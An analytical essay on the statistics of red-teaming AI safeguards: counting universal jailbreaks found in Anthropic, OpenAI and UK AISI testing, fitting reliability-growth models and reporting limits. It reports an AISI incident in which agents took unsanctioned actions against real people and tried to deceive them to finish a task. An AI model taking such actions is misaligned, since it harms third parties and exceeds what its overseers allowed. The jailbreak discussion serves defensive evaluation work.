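Most of these counts come from red-teaming, in which testers pose as attackers and try to get an AI model to answer requests it should refuse. A method that works is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on most or all of a fixed set of questions. In a growth model, each distinct jailbreak would count as a fault.

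### A bounty that found no universal jailbreak

Anthropic protects its Claude models partly with classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) describe a prize competition to break a prototype. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate that 183 people actively took part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

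The participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, so there were no universal jailbreaks. But nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. The number of discoveries is therefore nine or zero depending on the standard used, and the nine reports may describe fewer than nine weaknesses, since two participants can find the same one.

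One report seemed to be universal at first, but the researchers traced it to a mistake in how they had deployed the system and didn't count it against the classifiers. That is fair for judging the classifiers, but a manager deciding whether to release the whole system would probably want to count it.

The researchers estimated the effort by dividing the usage logs into blocks of time, adding up the blocks in which each person was active, and calibrating the result against a survey of self-reported hours. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they warn that self-reports may make it too high. Anthropic (2025), in a post also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the figure as more than 3,000 hours over two months. An error would affect the fitted total number of faults only if its size changed during the test, not if it inflated every hour equally.

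### A public challenge with dates

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

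This record comes closest to meeting the Goel–Okumoto model's requirements, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the test and reported the days of the discoveries. Placing each of the four discoveries at the middle of its day puts their average between day 5.75 and day 6.25, depending on how many came on each day. That is later than the test's midpoint of 3.5, so the fitted total is infinite. The delayed S-shaped curve also gives no finite total, even though it allows the average to come as late as two-thirds of the way through. Counting only the one universal jailbreak still gives an infinite total under Goel–Okumoto, but a total of one under Jelinski–Moranda.

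If discoveries came at a constant rate per day, all four would fall in the last two of the seven days only about 0.7% of the time, so the rate probably rose. Likely reasons are that participants had to work their way up through eight levels and that they learned as they went. Anthropic also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have drawn more effort later. It reported total hours but not hours per day, so outsiders cannot convert the dates into testing effort. If half the hours came in the last two days, all four discoveries would fall there one time in sixteen even at a constant rate per hour.

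Grading errors matter more when the count is this small. Anthropic used an automated grader to decide whether an answer was detailed enough, and found afterwards that the grader would have judged 0.26% of submissions differently on a second run. That rate is low, but one wrong verdict on a final question would have changed the count of four by a quarter. Anthropic regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

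The counts can also change in later accounts. A 2026 Anthropic post about the next version of the system describes a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak. The original post reports none in the bounty and one in the public demonstration, so the later post seems to combine the two.

### Four systems, four short records

The successor system has the most complete published counts. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Anthropic's classifiers in turn. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight questions, it elicits at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. They mainly report high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming queries, because the four versions received very different amounts of testing.

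| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | Finders' own reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 27 hours on average, for the four universal attacks |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 100 hours, for the one universal attack |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 33 hours on average |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 30 hours |

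They estimate total hours of effort only for the final system, at 1,736. The largest count in the table is 13. With half the faults found, an even chance of a finite upper limit on the total number of faults would take a count of about 98.

The last column gives the hours that participants say they spent developing each attack. These times don't help with fitting a growth model, which requires the point in the whole campaign at which each attack first worked. The single attack on the final system took 30 hours to develop, but those hours could have fallen anywhere among the 1,736, and the fitted total depends on where.

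The discovery rate falls from the first system to the last, and Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign of better protection. The evidence for this is reasonable for the first step but thin for the last. If the final system had the same discovery rate as the two-stage one, 198,000 queries would still have found at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. At the previous generation's rate, the figure would have been about 12%.

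Anthropic also changed the conditions before testing the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000, cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, and gave participants the earlier questions with their marking schemes. Cunningham and colleagues found that sample questions and marking schemes improved the submissions. An hour of testing was therefore probably more productive in the later campaigns, at least for finding universal attacks, and an attack that counted under the old questions might not have counted under the new ones.

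The count of discoveries restarts at zero with each new version, so joining the four records end to end, as if they came from one long test of one system, gives a misleading total. The joined record has 21 discoveries in about 1.69 million queries, with a falling rate. The Goel–Okumoto fit gives a total of 26, so five faults would seem to remain. But any drop in the rate came at least partly from Anthropic replacing the safeguards, so the estimate of five remaining faults would not describe any system that existed.

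### Safeguards that change while testers work

In Anthropic's campaigns, the safeguards stayed much the same while people attacked them, but in other evaluations developers repair the safeguards every few days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, worked this way with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the cycle: AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and testing started again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, but OpenAI does not give the hours AISI spent or the dates of the reports.

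The teams met about once a week, so if the safeguards changed about as often, each version accumulated roughly one discovery. OpenAI says it also ran three other campaigns totaling more than 5,000 hours of testing, but gives no count of discoveries alongside those hours. VentureBeat reports that in the ChatGPT Agent tests, sixteen researchers submitted 110 attempts, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and red teams found seven universal exploits.

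Repairs are sometimes nearly as quick as the Goel–Okumoto model assumes. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But a repair to an AI safeguard may not remove exactly one fault. Some of AISI's reports led OpenAI to train its classifiers further, which could block a family of attacks, including ones nobody had found yet, or open a gap somewhere else. After such a change, both the total number of faults and the detection rate per fault may be different, and the earlier discoveries provide little information about either.

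Sometimes there is hardly any discovery data for the version that is released. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, the document on testing published with the model, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. In OpenAI's other campaigns, the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. This shows that OpenAI had fixed the known faults, but not how many unknown ones there were.

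The same cycle continued with later models. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-5.6 that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours, and expected further testing to turn up similar ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked in 2026 that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer worked, then ran new rounds of automated attacks. Time spent rechecking old jailbreaks shouldn't count toward the test window T, because repeating old attacks can't reveal a new fault.

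### Tests that stop at the first discovery

AISI often reports how long its experts took to find one universal jailbreak. It found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing. For two models released six months apart, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

This is good evidence that the second model was harder to break, but it can't be used to estimate the total number of faults. The recorded window ends at the first discovery, and the time to first discovery gives information about the starting discovery rate but little or none about the total. Because the average discovery time equals the full length of the test, the Goel–Okumoto estimate of the total is infinite no matter how many faults there are. Under Jelinski–Moranda, every total fits the record equally well, so there is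 no estimate.

Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, called the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric" in a talk. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he said his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes to find one for other harmful requests on the same model. Some faults in a model are therefore perhaps thirty times easier to find than others, so a slowdown in discoveries across all categories combined would be weak evidence about the hard ones.

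Davies also expected attackers to develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders improved. This would raise the discovery rate per fault during a long campaign and might add faults that no earlier tester could have triggered.

### Effort in units that don't add up

Software testers could measure their effort in execution time. Red-teamers can count hours of human work, queries and, increasingly, hours of computing. OpenAI says in its 2026 card for GPT-5.6 that it spent over 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in equivalents of one standard chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. There is no obvious way to convert between those GPU-hours and the six hours of expert work that AISI needed for GPT-5.5.

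Human testing hours also differ in what they find. Nobody in the bounty found an attack that got Anthropic's two-stage system to answer all the questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. A total fitted to the bounty's five discoveries would at best have described what more bounty hunters of the same kind would find.

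AISI's testers, however, have advantages that attackers lack. In its work with OpenAI, AISI could see internal details of the safeguards and have some of them switched off, and OpenAI disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. This let AISI's testers accomplish far more per hour than outsiders could.

Outsiders may still find faults that insiders missed, because outsiders are far more numerous. After GPT-5 came out, the cybersecurity news outlet SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it, although it had undergone about 5,000 hours of testing before release, according to an OpenAI spokesperson. The claimed jailbreaks were not necessarily universal, so they don't show that OpenAI's testers missed the kind of fault they were looking for.

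### Clusters of discoveries

An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how badly the model's assumption of independent discoveries can fail. AISI had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, on the open internet and with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions but says they were not separate incidents. Most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

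Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the runs, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 17 actions had occurred independently across Mythos 5's 43 runs, about 14 runs would have contained at least one, but only nine did. Those nine runs weren't independent of each other either, because one agent left accounts and material online that later agents found and reused. AISI also found that it had set up the task incorrectly in some runs, which made the task look impossible to solve as intended.

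An analyst could defensibly enter 19 actions, ten runs or the four main behaviours that AISI describes into a model as the number of discoveries. If each fault is counted once, when testers first find it, the number is closer to four than to 19. The choice has a large effect on how precise the estimate appears, because chance alone gives a Poisson count of 19 a typical error of about 23%, and a count of four an error of 50%. Entering all 19 would give a much narrower interval than the evidence supports.

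A test may also reveal something nobody was looking for. In this incident, AISI was measuring hacking skill and found that agents would try to deceive real people to complete a task.

### Discoveries of what a model can do

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities mostly publish scores, and it is hard to extract a list of discoveries from them. For example, AISI staff spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffolding (the tools, instructions and program structure around it) for cyber tasks. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the new version needed only about 13% as many tokens (units of text processed) as the old one to reach a 25% success rate.

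To fit a growth model, we would need to know which changes helped and when the team found each one. AISI describes changes to the agent's command-line tool, instructions and architecture, but reports only their combined gain. We therefore know the length of the search but not the number of discoveries. That number might not even be well defined, since one change may help only in combination with another.

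Completing a whole task for the first time is closer to a discrete discovery. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's simulated attacks on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had not completed it. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so with slightly worse luck the evaluators would have recorded that GPT-5.5 couldn't do it either.

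AISI also found that performance kept improving up to its limits of 50 million tokens (units of text) per attempt on shorter tasks and 100 million on the simulated networks, with no sign that the search was running out of things to find. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rightly calls the company's evaluations a lower bound on capability and says that more prompting, further training, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more.

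### Has anyone fitted the model?

According to Pai, a Goel–Okumoto fit needs the number of failures in each testing interval and the time at which each interval ended. Anthropic's public demonstration comes close, with four discoveries dated to two days, but its hours are known only as a total. Cunningham and colleagues give one interval per system. The fit always fails with a single interval, because all the discoveries are placed at its middle and their average time is therefore exactly the midpoint of testing.

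Nobody appears to have published a Goel–Okumoto fit to the discoveries of an AI evaluation, although one may exist in an internal document or an obscure venue. The nearest precedent is a study of security flaws in web browsers, *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013). It found that a model Anderson had derived from reliability growth models, without testing it on data, was inappropriate for the browsers, and called this the first evidence that reliability and security obey different laws. In Anderson's model, the failure rate falls in inverse proportion to testing time. Goel–Okumoto uses a different curve, so it might still fit the browser data better. But the result suggests that a curve's record on ordinary software faults is a poor reason to trust it on flaws that people are deliberately looking for.

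## What can be reported from a handful of discoveries?

A team with five discoveries can make several narrower claims, even though it can't estimate the total number of faults. The 30-day record with faults found on days 1, 3, 6, 11 and 18 is an example, assuming the team tested for 50 hours every day, or 1,500 hours in all.

### A trend test before any fit

The team should start with the Laplace trend statistic, which is −1.86 for this record. If the discovery rate were constant, a value this low would occur only about 3% of the time, so the team can report that discoveries probably slowed down.

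Most short records give a test value closer to zero, which is easy to misread as evidence of a constant discovery rate. With five discoveries, the test usually misses a slowdown even when testing has found 90% of the faults. By the normal approximation, it detects the slowdown at the one-sided 5% level about 38% of the time in that case, and about 11% of the time when testing has found half the faults.

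The statistic can also show that the discovery rate is rising. For the four discoveries in Anthropic's week-long public demonstration, U is about 2.5 if they came on day 6 on average. The team needs to know whether the rate is rising before going further, because the limits below assume that it isn't.

### An upper limit on the discovery rate

If discoveries arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the number found in T hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT. After n discoveries, the 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which n or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. With no discoveries, e^(−λT) = 0.05, so the limit is λ = 3.00/T. With one discovery, e^(−λT)(1 + λT) = 0.05, so the limit is λ = 4.74/T.

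| Discoveries | Upper limit on the expected count (λT) | Hours | Upper limit per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1,700 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 3,700 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 1,500 | 7.0 |

The first three rows are close to the records of Anthropic's first bounty, its final 2026 system and its public demonstration. The last row is the invented example, where the observed rate was 3.3 per 1,000 hours.

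These limits are only as accurate as the number of hours used to calculate them. Using the mean estimate for the first bounty in *Constitutional Classifiers*, 4,720 hours, lowers the limit from 1.0 to 0.64 per 1,000 hours, and the 90% interval for those hours gives limits from 0.92 to 0.40. Teams also have to decide whose effort counts. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants whose refusal rate was above 5%, because others might have been using the bounty program for something else. Counting everyone would have lowered the rates without making the safeguards stronger.

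The limit still holds if the discovery rate fell during the test, because the current rate is then below the average, but it may be too low if the rate rose. In the public demonstration, all four discoveries came on two days. If testing hours were spread evenly, those days had about 1,060 hours of testing, and the limit for them alone is about 8.7 per 1,000 hours, compared with 2.5 for the whole demonstration.

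The limit also applies only to effort like that used in the tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the cap on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability. A limit from tests with a low cap is therefore weak evidence about attackers with larger computing budgets.

A low limit on the discovery rate can still allow many discoveries after release. At a rate of 1 per 1,000 hours, outsiders with the same skills would make 50 discoveries in 50,000 hours of attacking a system, unless the faults start to run out.

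### A forecast for the near future

A forecast of the next stretch of testing depends much less on the choice of curve than an estimate of the total number of faults does. For the example record, the Goel–Okumoto fit predicts 0.05 discoveries in the next three days and a constant rate predicts 0.5, so zero is the most likely count under both. The predictions differ more over the next 30 days, at 0.2 and 5.

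Jean developed prediction intervals for this purpose. The fitted curve gives an expected number u for the further period. There are two sources of error, the random variation of a Poisson count, whose variance is u, and the uncertainty in the fitted curve, whose variance is V. The simplest 95% interval is

u ± 1.96·√(u + V).

Jean cut two failure records partway through, fitted the Goel–Okumoto curve to the first part and forecast the rest. The actual counts fell inside all the resulting 95% intervals. The intervals below are recalculated from Jean's rounded estimates with the simple formula.

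| Failures in the first part | Further testing | Forecast | Approximate 95% interval | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in 15 hours | 13.7 hours | 19 | 0 to 39 | 26 |
| 147 in 2.5 hours | 2.1 hours | 45 | 16 to 74 | 60 |

Both forecasts were about a quarter too low, and the intervals are wide despite the large counts. Forecasts of all remaining failures, made at the same points, were much less certain: 30 with a standard error of 21 for the first record, and 75 with a standard error of 34 for the second.

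Jean also tested the intervals on simulated programs with expected totals of 50, 100 and 200 faults. The intervals contained the actual count close to the intended 95% of the time, except when testers had found only about half the faults. In that case, intervals for the number of faults found in a further period four times as long as the test were extremely wide, and still contained the actual count slightly less often than intended. Some of the intervals for all remaining faults had no upper limit.

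None of these simulations had as few as five discoveries. A team with so few can use a cruder forecast that requires no curve, only the assumption that the discovery rate doesn't rise. Suppose the team has found n faults in T hours and finds m more in the next h hours. If the rate is constant, each of the n + m discoveries has a chance of h/(T + h) of falling in the extra hours, and the chance is lower if the rate is falling. The 95% upper limit is the largest m for which the chance that m or more of the n + m discoveries fall in the extra hours is still above 5%.

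After five discoveries in 1,500 hours, the upper limit is four more in the next 350 hours. After no discoveries in 3,000 hours, the upper limit is one in the next 300 hours and four in the next 3,000.

### Repeat finds

Software testers usually discard duplicate reports, but duplicates contain information about the total number of faults that is missing from discovery dates. If testers keep finding the same few faults, they have probably found most of those that are easy to reach, but if almost every fault they find is new, many more probably remain.

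Suppose the team left the safeguard unchanged and logged every find, including repeats. The table shows three possible records for the five faults, A to E. Let S be the total number of finds, n₁ the number of faults found exactly once, and n₂ the number found exactly twice.

| Finds of A, B, C, D, E | S | n₁ | n₂ | Chance that the next find is new (n₁/S) | Estimated minimum total, n + n₁²/(2n₂) |
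|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 9.5 |
| 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 6.0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | none |

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next find is new. Faults found only once nearly went unfound, so their share of the finds indicates how often testers would run into faults they have not yet seen. The estimate works well with large samples. *Asymptotic normality of a nonparametric estimator of sample coverage* (2009) applies it to more than 2,500 gene fragments from a tomato flower and gives a 95% interval of 54% to 58% for the chance that the next fragment represents a new gene. With nine finds, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and the formula is unreliable for so small a sample.

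The last column is Chao's estimate of the minimum total number of faults. It allows for some faults being easier to find than others.

1. Let λ be the expected number of times that testers find a particular fault. They miss it with probability e^(−λ), find it once with probability λe^(−λ) and find it twice with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2.
2. Adding these probabilities over all faults gives the expected numbers f₀, f₁ and f₂ of faults found never, once and twice.
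3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f₁² is at most f₀ times 2f₂. So f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂), with equality when all faults are equally easy to find.

Replacing f₁ and f₂ with the observed counts gives the formula in the table. This estimates a lower bound, so it can exceed the true total by chance. Finding fault C once more lowers the estimate from 9.5 to 6. A common correction for small samples replaces n₁²/(2n₂) with n₁(n₁ − 1)/(2(n₂ + 1)), which gives estimates of 6.5 for the first record and 15 for the third.

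Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, apply the method to a cholera epidemic in an Indian village. Of the 55 households with cases, 32 had one case and 16 had two. The formula gives 55 + 32²/(2 × 16), or 87 infected households, including those in which nobody fell ill. Their conservative 95% lower confidence limit is about 69, which is the safer figure to report.

### Why there is no matching upper limit

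No method can give a reliable upper limit on the total number of faults without strong assumptions, because the discovery record looks almost the same whether or not the system has many faults that are very hard to find. Mao and Lindsay prove that if a method always gives a finite upper limit, there are populations for which its interval almost never contains the true number.

An upper limit that is valid for every population must therefore often be infinite. By their formulas, a valid 95% limit is infinite at least 60% of the time if testing finds half the faults on average, and at least 80% of the time if it finds a quarter. These figures hold however many faults there are, so a larger program doesn't solve the problem.

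### Repeats in a red-teaming campaign

Repeat counts are informative only if the finds are independent. If testers share successful methods, they will find too many repeats, and both estimates will be too low. If a bounty pays only for new attacks, participants have little reason to report old ones. Too many faults will then seem to have been found only once, and the estimated minimum could exceed the true total.

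A developer that repairs each fault immediately loses the chance to see it again. One solution is to test an unrepaired copy of the system while repairing the version that users will get.

### Estimating what language models know but have not shown

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a language model knows beyond what it has said from how often its answers repeat. In one experiment, they asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem came up.

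They then used a smoothed version of Good–Turing to predict how many new theorems would appear in t times as many further queries:

unseen = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + hₖnₖ, where hₛ = −(−t)ˢ · P(Bin(k, 1/(t + 1)) ≥ s).

Here nₛ is the number of theorems named exactly s times, and Bin(k, 1/(t + 1)) is the number of successes in k trials with success probability 1/(t + 1). The weights alternate in sign, and k sets how many of the counts to use. Li and colleagues set t to 100 and chose k from 6, 8 and 10. In a third experiment, they asked each model 1,000 times to invent a job it might find appealing.

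| Model | Task | Distinct answers seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Theorems | 702 | 1,189 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | Theorems | 868 | 1,064 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | Theorems | 100 | 515 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Jobs | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | Jobs | 3 | 10 |

ChatGPT-3.5-turbo named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total was lower because it named fewer rare ones. Ranking two systems by a count of what testers have seen can therefore put them in the wrong order.

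The job estimates are much weaker. With k = 8, a job that a model names exactly once adds 7.6 to the estimate, so one rare answer could account for the whole difference between 3 and 10. Li and colleagues suggest that the two models with few distinct jobs simply gave less varied answers.

The longest extrapolations also have not been tested directly. Li and colleagues hid part of the theorem data and accurately predicted what it contained, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the part they used, whereas the published totals extrapolate 100-fold. They also note that estimates stop growing at around t = 80. The formula causes this whether or not a model's knowledge is running out, because each weight approaches a fixed number as t grows (6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1 when k is 6).

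Their method needs items that a program can verify, count and match. They say it would be hard to apply to proof techniques, because one proof can use several and a machine can't easily identify them. Attacks on AI safeguards pose a similar problem, since testers may disagree about whether two jailbreaks are the same.

### Stopping when a score is precise

Some recent tools help evaluators decide when to stop testing, but they address a different question. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI program that checks whether a benchmark score is precise enough. It calculates a credible interval, which is a range of plausible values for the model's success rate, and stops testing when that interval is narrower than a chosen width or has stopped shrinking. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) also argues that fixed-size benchmarks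 are inefficient.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 questions asked ten times each. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the planned trials. Scores from the shortened runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

A success rate on a fixed set of questions must lie between 0 and 1, so repeated trials can estimate it precisely. The number of undiscovered faults has no such upper limit. Optstop also assumes that the order of the results doesn't matter, and requires evaluators to randomise the order of the questions. But a discovery curve depends on the order of the results, because that order shows whether faults are running out.

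AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, because the purpose of a test can be to find a single success. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of its interval by five before deciding whether to stop. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, though Pilditch tested it separately.

With the default multiplier and a target width of 0.05, the real interval must be narrower than 0.01. If we ignore the prior and differences between questions, about 350 failures in a row would make it that narrow. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average would fail 350 in a row about 70% of the time. The resulting score would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the model lacks the capability.

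### Wording for a report with five discoveries

For the example record, with the repeat finds from the first row of the table, an evaluation report could say the following.

> Our testers spent 1,500 hours over 30 days attacking one unchanged version of the safeguard. They found five distinct ways to defeat it, on days 1, 3, 6, 11 and 18. The discoveries came earlier than we would expect at a constant rate (Laplace statistic −1.86, one-sided probability about 3%), which is some evidence that the rate fell. The average rate was 3.3 discoveries per 1,000 hours, with a 95% upper limit of 7.0. If the rate does not rise, testers with the same skills, tools and access should find at most four more in the next 350 hours (95% limit). Testers found these five ways nine times in all, and found three of them only once. Others may well remain, but we do not estimate the total because our data do not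 give an upper limit on it.

The report shouldn't say that testing found 97% of the weaknesses, or that about 5.2 exist, because both figures come from the Goel–Okumoto fit, and a 95% interval for that total has no upper limit. It also shouldn't treat the falling discovery rate as proof that the number of weaknesses is finite.

If the trend test had found no slowdown, the report should state that the record was too short to tell whether the rate was falling, not that the rate was constant. If testers had found nothing, the report could give 3.00/T as an upper limit on the rate, but it shouldn't state that the safeguard has no weaknesses.

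The wording applies only to the version tested. If the developer repairs all five weaknesses and someone checks that the five attacks no longer work, the report can say so. It shouldn't apply the old limit on the rate to the repaired version.
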